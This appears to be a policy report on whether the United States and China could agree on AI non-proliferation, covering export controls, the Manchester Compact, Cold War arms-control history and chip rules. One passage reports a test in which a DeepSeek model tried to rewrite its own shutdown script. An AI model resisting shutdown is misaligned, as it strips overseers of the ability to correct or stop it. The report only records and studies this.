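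The ministry also said that China was willing to work with other countries, on equal terms, to prevent the proliferation of AI technology and loss of control over it. This could be an opening for Ferguson's regime. But a commentary in HK01, a Hong Kong news outlet, presents the list mainly as a way to protect China's best technology and gain leverage against American chip controls. A government with that aim might trade away some of its own controls, which would undermine non-proliferation.

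The consultation ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. But exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), in The Straits Times, interpreted the message as being that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models but was not doing so now.

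Companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive cyber abilities of new models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek said on 3 December that it would remain committed to open weights but would require separate approval to publish them, even for a model it had already cleared for its own servers.

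The distinction between hosted models and downloadable weights makes sense, because a company can monitor and filter what people do on its servers, while anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the company's guardrails. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them.

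DeepSeek will also compare each new model with the strongest one already available for download. If a rival has published an equally dangerous model, another release may add little risk. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious company will determine how dangerous a model the others are willing to release.

### The objections of other countries

Many governments resent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a rule that the powerful made for everyone else. India has called it "nuclear apartheid", and countries without nuclear weapons complain that the five recognized nuclear powers never kept their promise to disarm. A rule made by the United States and China would be even more exclusive, and it would restrict a technology that countries want for hospitals, factories and schools as well as armies.

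Other countries would also have to rely on two governments that can cut them off. In 2026 the Trump administration blocked access to Fable, which caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, according to *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* (Manthorpe). Open weights offer some protection, since nobody can switch off a model that runs on a country's own computers. But Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft controls create uncertainty for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

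A country without access to a Mythos-level model would also find it harder to fix its software before somebody attacked it. If the two powers wanted most countries to comply willingly, as Coe and Vaynman's theory requires, they would have to offer something like the nuclear treaty's right to civilian technology, such as guaranteed access to strong hosted models and help with cyber defence. But countries might not trust a guarantee from a government that had recently cut off access.

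The United States and China may also be unable to stop proliferation by themselves. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan notes that capable models are already cheap and widely available. The collection's essays, by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, consider whether cooperation between the two countries would be enough or whether others would need to join and build up their own defences.

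### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to give more countries a say. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies that includes the United States, China and India, will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20's leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

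On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). They would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and that independent experts can check developers' work. AI would also have to serve the public good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

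The last guardrail comes closest to non-proliferation. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". He did not say who would decide which actors were good, or whether anyone could still publish the weights of a powerful model. China and the countries that build on Chinese weights would want answers to both questions before signing an agreement.

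Burnham told the United Nations in September that his inspiration was the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026). The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other governments. If they accepted, Britain could help with checks that Washington and Beijing would not trust each other to do.

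The American government opposes much of this. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

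A Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos says that Burnham will need approval from both the United States and China, and will probably favour private talks over any major move in Miami. One official described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on testing and incident reports without the two powers, but it could not stop American or Chinese companies from publishing a model. Anthropic's 18 months will have passed by the Manchester summit, and Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

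## What a cold war is, and whether it rules out arms control

A cold war does not necessarily rule out arms control, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their arms agreements while they were still enemies. If it did, Burnham's compact and Ferguson's non-proliferation regime would have little chance of success, because both need help from the United States and China, which Ferguson thinks are already in a second cold war.

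### Six features to check

The American-Soviet cold war involved lasting hostility, an arms race and allied blocs. The two economies were also largely separate, the governments promoted rival ideologies, and they fought proxy wars by backing opposite sides in other countries' conflicts.

| Feature | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting hostility | About four decades, with thaws | About a decade, though the leaders met three times in 2026 |
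| Arms race | More than 30,000 nuclear warheads each at their peaks | A fast Chinese nuclear build-up and a race in AI |
| Allied blocs | NATO and the Warsaw Pact | Dozens of American treaty allies, but only one Chinese, North Korea |
| Separate economies | About 1 percent of American goods trade in 1979, a good year | About 11 percent of American goods trade in 2024, less since the tariffs of 2025 |
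| Rival ideologies | Both tried to convert other countries | Different systems, but China makes little effort to export its own |
| Proxy wars | Korea, Vietnam, Angola, Afghanistan | None on that scale |

The rivalry between the United States and China closely resembles the Cold War in its hostility and arms race, but the comparison is poor for economies and proxy wars. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would make it a third nuclear superpower.

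### The argument over the label

Ferguson accepted the label early, saying in 2020 that the new contest is "sufficiently similar to deserve the name" (quoted in Fair Observer's *Cold War II Has No Script*, 2026). In Pictet's *In focus* he borrows George Orwell's 1945 description of a cold war, a "peace that is no peace", and points to rivalry over technology, ideology and geopolitics. In a 2023 interview with the Hoover Institution he called the new cold war more dangerous than the first. In a later Hoover conversation he compared Ukraine to South Korea and South Vietnam, citing China's backing of Russia. That comparison is strained, because Russia invaded Ukraine for its own reasons and is hardly a Chinese client.

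In 2021, the historians Hal Brands and John Lewis Gaddis thought the world was entering a cold war if the term means a long rivalry between great powers, but not if it means a repeat of the American-Soviet one.

The political scientist Thomas Christensen rejected the label that year. He argued that the United States and China are not fighting over how other countries should govern themselves, that the world economy does not divide easily into two, and that China leads no alliance like the Soviet one. Fair Observer also rejects it, because neither country has a mission comparable to spreading communism or consumer capitalism, but considers the lack of a mission a danger in itself. Van Jackson and Michael Brenes object to thinking in terms of rivalry, arguing in *The Rivalry Peril*, the subject of APLN's *Book Talk*, that great-power competition threatens peace and weakens democracy.

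Most of this disagreement is about which features are essential. By this report's definition the relationship is a cold war, though a lopsided one, since only the United States has a large alliance system. That alone is little evidence of whether the two governments could limit AI. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that states have signed arms agreements whether relations were good or bad. They argue that a government can make a deal with a rival it does not trust, as long as it believes the rival would also gain.

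### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to protect its communist government from an American invasion and partly to make up for the Soviet Union's shortage of long-range missiles. An American spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites and invade the island, but he ordered the navy to turn back ships carrying weapons, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider.

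Both leaders then found out how little they controlled. On 27 October a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. The same day another American plane strayed over Siberia, and American destroyers dropped small warning charges on a Soviet submarine, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, had urged Khrushchev to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded.

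That evening the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, offered the Soviet ambassador a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey within months. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles.

Some senior American officials had put the odds of nuclear war at 50-50, according to Common Dreams' *Toward Dialogue and Survival in a Perilous Time*. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear adviser, stopped paying into his pension because he did not expect to grow old. Within ten months of the crisis the two governments had agreed to set up the hotline and signed the partial test ban.

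Fear was one of several reasons. Fallout from nuclear tests was turning up in milk, and Khrushchev's open quarrel with China made an understanding with Washington more attractive. Kennedy also made the first move, saying in a speech on 10 June 1963 that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. Soviet newspapers printed the speech.

The crisis also sped up the arms race. Soviet leaders concluded that they had backed down because they were weaker, and the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly warned an American official that it would never happen again. The Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles by the time the SALT talks opened.

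### The INF Treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took much longer and followed no single emergency. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any city in Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. President Ronald Reagan proposed in 1981 that neither country should have any such missiles. Many American officials expected Moscow to refuse, because only the Soviet missiles were already in place.

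In 1982 the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out.

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and soon replaced Gromyko, the foreign minister since 1957. The Soviet economy was struggling under the cost of the armed forces, and the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within about ten minutes. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that the United States first accept limits on its planned missile defences.

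American officials could not tell how far Gorbachev would go. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) describes a meeting in Reagan's Miami hotel on 10 September 1987. His advisers gave him a list of unresolved issues, with verification at the top, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials were studying Reagan too. In a December 1986 memo, they noted his falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales, and his party's losses in the midterm elections.

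The two leaders signed the treaty that December, and by 1991 their countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Egel and Vaynman stress that the Americans signed despite unresolved complaints about Soviet cheating, including one about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

American pressure, a common explanation for the treaty, can explain it only in part. Without the missiles it deployed in 1983, the United States would have had much less to trade, but those same missiles led to a walkout under one Soviet leader and a treaty under another.

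### Upheaval as an opening

Vaynman thinks the missing part is domestic politics. When a rival has a new leader, a new cabinet or mass protests, other governments become less sure that its old policies will continue. She argues that this uncertainty makes arms control more likely, although most people expect it to make governments cautious.

Her argument starts with how likely a government thinks its rival is to cheat. A government that puts the chance at 90 percent signs nothing, while one that puts it at 10 percent hardly needs a treaty, because both countries can hold back informally. Upheaval moves either estimate towards 50 percent.

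An invented example shows why the kind of agreement changes too. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 points to a government if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the government loses 10 points without monitoring, 5 with self-reporting, which gives some warning, and none with inspections, which catch the cheating in time. Self-reporting itself subtracts 1 point and inspections subtract 3, mainly because they expose secrets. Signing nothing is worth zero.

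| Chance that the rival cheats | No monitoring | Self-reporting | Inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Light agreement |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 1 | Intrusive agreement |
| 90% | −8 | −4.5 | −2 | No agreement |

A government on fairly good terms with its rival wants a written agreement when its estimate of the chance that the rival will cheat rises from 10 to 30 percent. Vaynman calls this hedging. A government whose estimate falls from 90 to 60 percent still expects its rival to cheat, but now thinks a deal with inspections is worth trying. Vaynman calls this risking, and the INF Treaty is her main example.

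In February 1999, after a modest thaw and changes of government in both countries, India and Pakistan hedged by agreeing at Lahore to notify each other of missile tests, without inspectors. A few months later they were fighting in the Kargil district of Kashmir, so the light agreement did not guarantee peace.

The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia was even less detailed, given its subject. It required each country to cut its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Its text was less than two pages long, compared with more than 500 for the START I treaty of 1991, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the Treaty of Moscow* (2002). Relations between the two governments were good enough at the time for them to rely on START I for inspections.

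Vaynman's 2014 dissertation tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She measured upheaval by changes of leader or cabinet and, separately, by demonstrations, riots and strikes. She used regression models to compare pairs of states that signed agreements with pairs that did not, controlling for other influences such as the balance of power. Both kinds of upheaval made an agreement more likely. As she expected, their effect on the amount of monitoring depended on how the two states had got along before.

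Her summary of the results gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Even a large effect would leave agreements rare. There have been about 225 since 1713 by the book's count, fewer than one a year across all the world's rivals. If two rivals had a 1 percent chance of signing in an ordinary year and upheaval doubled it, the chance would still be only 2 percent.

The data also mix very different kinds of treaties and unrest. They include treaties that victors imposed on defeated countries, and a foreign government may learn nothing about arms policy from a riot over food prices.

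Upheaval can also wreck an agreement. *Re-election and Renegotiation* uses a game-theory model in which one government might lose an election during the talks, and finds that this threat can either help the negotiators or make the talks fail. For example, a new Iranian president elected in 2013 helped make the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran possible, and a new American president abandoned it in 2018.

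### China and the United States in 2026

Many American hawks are close to the 90 percent end of Vaynman's scale. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, argues that China wants AI arms control because American companies would obey the rules while the Communist Party let its own people ignore them, and because China is behind in important parts of the field. Ferguson also thinks that being behind gives China a reason to negotiate, but he considers this an opportunity rather than a trap. He and the Institute disagree mainly about whether anyone could catch China cheating.

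Chinese politics has given the hawks little reason to revise their estimate. Xi has led the country since 2012 and has removed many senior generals. One was He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, whom the party expelled in October 2025. These removals are a kind of upheaval, but they may only have tightened Xi's control, and American officials would need some sign that they could change China's foreign policy.

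Chinese officials have more reason to be unsure about the United States. Trump has publicly changed his mind about AI several times this year, and the technology has opponents in both parties. In polls Ferguson cites, 76 percent of Americans think AI needs regulation, and almost 80 percent of Trump's voters want more regulation. Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 48 data centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether Americans will still want to race in a few years, and they might also conclude that no American promise will outlast the next election.

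The theory predicts that rivals this suspicious of each other would sign either an intrusive agreement or none. The AI dialogue and the promised incident channel do not contradict this, because a government loses little if its rival breaks a promise to talk. Negotiations between the two governments over a cap on training or a ban on a dangerous ability would test the prediction.

Trump's reputation as a hawk could help if he ever wanted such a deal. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (*The Ratification Premium*, 2018) argue that a dove can also get an arms treaty approved at home, but has to make more concessions to do it. President Barack Obama, for instance, committed about $85 billion to the nuclear weapons complex while seeking Senate votes for a treaty with Russia in 2010.

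### Whether it takes a disaster

Many people expect the United States and China to agree on serious limits only after AI has caused a catastrophe. Cuba is the usual example. But crises have led to arming at least as readily as to restraint:

| Crisis | What followed |
|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | American military spending roughly tripled |
| Berlin crisis, 1961 | The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing and exploded the largest bomb ever |
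| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | The hotline and the test ban, but also the Soviet missile build-up |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | The United States shelved the SALT II treaty and spent more on arms |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | A convention on reporting nuclear accidents, five months later |
| Indian exercise near Pakistan, 1986–87 | A 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites |
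| Taiwan Strait crisis, 1995–96 | China sped up its military modernisation |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States |

These are selected cases, so counting them proves nothing, but they suggest a pattern. Governments tended to accept limits or reporting duties after an accident or near miss that both wanted to avoid repeating. They tended to arm when one had used force or humiliated the other. The Cuban missile crisis was both a near miss and a humiliation, and it led governments both to accept such measures and to arm.

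If a runaway AI agent shut down hospitals in both countries, the disaster might encourage arms control, as Chernobyl did. But if Chinese officials thought the American military had sent the agent, they would more likely build up their own forces, as the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis. Officials would also need a draft agreement ready to sign. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev could draw on five years of test ban talks, whereas American and Chinese diplomats have barely begun to define an AI incident.

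The INF Treaty is also evidence against the claim that arms control requires a disaster. The nearest thing to a disaster was a NATO exercise in November 1983, which some Soviet officials feared was cover for an attack. Reagan later wrote that he had been surprised to learn how much they feared the United States, and this may have softened his stance toward the Soviet Union. But the treaty was still four years away and required a new Soviet leader.

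### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty, for which Obama had needed Senate votes in 2010, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads (vanden Heuvel, 2026). Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, explains in CISAC's *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* that it also limited missiles and launchers and included ways to verify the numbers.

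New START had stopped working long before it expired. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, calls what remained a "hollow shell".

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year. Trump told the New York Times in January, "If it expires, it expires," and said he wanted a better agreement that included more countries, according to the Quincy Institute (2026).

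Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend the treaty on the war in Ukraine and on American worries that China's build-up had left the US arsenal too small. The introduction to an essay by the former negotiator Edward Ifft considers whether the governments let the treaty lapse deliberately or whether staff turnover under a new administration hindered an extension. If turnover played a part, domestic upheaval made agreement harder in this case, contrary to Vaynman's theory.

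New START was formally in force for 15 years, but inspections took place for only about nine. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted roughly 30 years before the United States withdrew. It left the INF treaty after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. An arms treaty can therefore remain in force after the leaders who signed it leave office, but not indefinitely. China's part in New START's end also shows how a country outside a treaty can undermine it. The United States and China would face the same problem if they limited their own AI models and companies in a third country then caught up.

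AI also changes much faster than missiles do, so an agreement on it could quickly become outdated. Perry World House thinks people overstate this problem, at least for nuclear forces, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. That is a fair point about rules on military use, but better algorithms could make a cap on training compute obsolete within a year or two.

Albertson still wants a new treaty with Russia and thinks formal agreements make sense even between governments that deeply distrust each other. He would focus on inspections and shared information and leave out numerical limits. Daley's hypothetical AI agreement is similar in that it requires notice but sets no caps.

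## Signs of a split into two AI blocs

Governments that distrust each other can sign agreements, but they can also divide other countries between them while they talk. Speeches are not enough to show whether the United States and China are doing this over AI. A good indicator is something outsiders can observe, such as a licence or a sales figure, that would differ depending on whether the two powers are moving towards agreed limits or separate blocs. It should also show whether other countries have to choose between the two, because rivals that only avoid each other's products have not formed blocs.

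Few measures meet all three conditions. American and Soviet leaders held summits throughout the Cold War, so another meeting between Trump and Xi proves little. Export controls are more informative, but the West kept them in place while signing arms treaties with Moscow. The controls show how far the two supply chains have separated, but not whether the governments could agree on a limit.

Six areas are worth watching: chips, rented compute, access to models, investment and talent, standards and institutions, and military alignment.

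### Chips sold to China

Nvidia's sales are the easiest measure of the chip trade. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts China's share of the company's revenue at 26 percent in 2021, the year before American controls on AI chips began, and 7.6 percent in the first nine months of 2025. The drop in share exaggerates the separation, because Nvidia's Chinese sales rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024 while its sales elsewhere grew faster.

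In December 2025 Trump partly reversed the policy and said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a powerful chip from an older generation, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter must show that the sales will not delay chip orders for American customers, and that China will get no more than half as many chips as customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test chips from each shipment.

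Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 AI chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Beijing then held up the imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese companies are short of computing power, but Beijing wants them to depend less on American technology.

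Even so, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. On 17 November its interim chief, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The US government still bars Nvidia's stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips from China.

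The United States and China now restrict the same trade, which makes the separation harder to undo. If the United States alone restricted it, a new president could reopen the market with one rule.

China's alternative is to make its own chips. Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Alibaba and Baidu design them, and Asianet Newsable cites Chinese media reports that Beijing has told state enterprises to avoid Nvidia's. Manufacturing is the weak point. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories must print their finest circuits in several passes with older equipment, which raises costs and spoils more chips. This helps explain the very low estimates of Chinese output that McGuire and Anthropic use. Programmers have also written most AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that software to Huawei's chips takes work.

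A real split would come if a leading Chinese company trained a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips and Huawei began exporting similar chips in large numbers. Other countries would then have a second supplier, and Washington would have more reason to make them choose. Washington applied some pressure of this kind in May 2025, when the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips might violate American export rules. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Ascend chips, then withdrew the statement within days.

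### The Megaspeed affair

Controls on sales achieve less if the chips reach China anyway. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, obtained advanced Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are investigating whether it smuggled them into China, according to CBS News' *GOP lawmakers negotiating for Jensen Huang to appear before Congress*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

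The case became a political crisis because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations groundless, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

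In prepared testimony to congressional leaders on 1 December, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". The Justice and Commerce departments say that Nvidia itself put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Representative Gregory Meeks, who attended the closed session, said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China against the rules, though not specifically Nvidia's.

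The Commerce Department has since barred Megaspeed from buying advanced technology without a licence. Nvidia says it will require customers to use software that tracks its chips. The software is meant to catch smugglers, but it could also help with the inventory of chips that an arms control agreement would need.

The Senate held its own hearing on 3 December. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that the door to China "be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of lying about smuggling and the administration of letting it happen. No court has ruled on these accusations. Both parties want tighter controls, and the Democrats, who take over Congress in January, plan more hearings. Pressure for tighter controls is therefore likely to continue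 whatever Trump wants.

### The November rule on remote access

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may be able to rent them abroad. According to The National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as American controls tightened, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The announcement in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) states that the National Security Council and Bessent's Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale says in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this unusual wording points to a split inside the government.

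The rule sets its limit in units of total processing performance (TPP). To calculate a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). 758 H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s, exceed that threshold.

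If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 758 of them would need 38 days for a training run of 10²⁴ operations and more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. Training the largest Chinese model released by October used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take these chips two years. The limit therefore allows small projects but not the training of a frontier model. A company might try to rent 700 chips from each of several data centres, but the bureau adds up the capacity of sites that share work as a single system, and training one model across them would probably count as sharing work.

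The rule applies to any customer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would therefore count as Chinese. The rule also covers outside firms that train models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

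The bureau now interprets a separate test from 2023 to mean that an exporter also needs a licence if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The bureau says this was always the law. That surprised the industry, because the bureau had earlier advised that selling computing power was a service outside its rules.

"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it did not know, a chip seller must collect the data centre's records on the data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide them, the bureau presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs a licence at that point. One that already has such a customer must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect. The National Law Review (2026) expected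 the rule to take effect on 19 November, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027.

The rule has some odd gaps. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government sees a high risk of smuggling there. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. American companies can therefore expand their data centres in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian competitors can.

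At the same time, the bureau withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced. The rule would have controlled exports of some model weights and sorted countries into tiers, with unrestricted access to chips for close allies, limits for most countries, and almost no access for countries under arms embargoes. A customer outside the top tier could have bought chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the new rule counts only what Chinese and other restricted companies use.

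The Diffusion Rule came close to officially dividing countries into blocs, whereas the new rule mostly sorts customers. A German data centre may buy as many American chips as it likes, provided it does not rent many of them to a Chinese company. The choice is left to firms and, in the five listed countries, partly to governments, since the bureau will consider their export controls and cooperation.

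The rule may not survive a court challenge. The bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over rented compute. The House passed the bill in January, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law.

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. Two days later Xi hosted Trump in Shenzhen. The split would become much deeper if Beijing punished foreign data centres for complying with the US rule, because they would lose business from one country or the other whether or not they complied.

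### Comparison with CoCom

During the first Cold War, the United States and its allies used CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and civilian goods with military uses, such as computers. Any member could veto another's request for an exception, but CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

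The members often disagreed. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter list they had applied to China since the Korean War, because it wanted the trade. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make submarine propellers quieter. When the sale became public in 1987, US lawmakers smashed a Toshiba radio on the Capitol lawn, and Congress later imposed sanctions on both companies.

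The United States wrote the November rule alone, without such a committee, and expects foreign companies to obey it. A closer precedent is from 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within five months.

Washington is in a stronger position now, because no company outside the United States sells a full substitute for Nvidia's chips in comparable numbers. Washington also fines foreign companies directly. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending sensors and car software to Huawei without the required American licences.

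Chipmaking machines are a partial exception to this unilateral approach. Japan and the Netherlands, which make many of the best ones, adopted their own controls in 2023. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the United States forced both countries into the dispute. A permanent allied committee with a shared list of chips, models and cloud services, and a veto over exceptions, would be clearer evidence of a bloc than anything Washington does alone.

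### Access to American models

The two countries never fully shared their models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in mainland China. But until June 2026 customers in London or Delhi could buy most American models on the same terms as customers in New York.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort customers by nationality.

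The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's guardrails. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

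The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to address security risks and work with officials on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the administration approved.

The order treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese laboratory, so it did not follow the boundary of any bloc. A power that wanted to lead a bloc would have exempted its allies. The order also made Chinese open-weight models more attractive to those allies.

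### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation divides the United States and China. In February 2026 Anthropic said Moonshot had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude models. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. He also said the company had used Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to its own design changes.

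Moonshot would have had access to Fable 5 for six weeks at most before releasing Kimi K3, which limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, switched it off on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out in July. That access could still have helped in the last stage of training. The exchanges that Anthropic reported in February involved earlier models.

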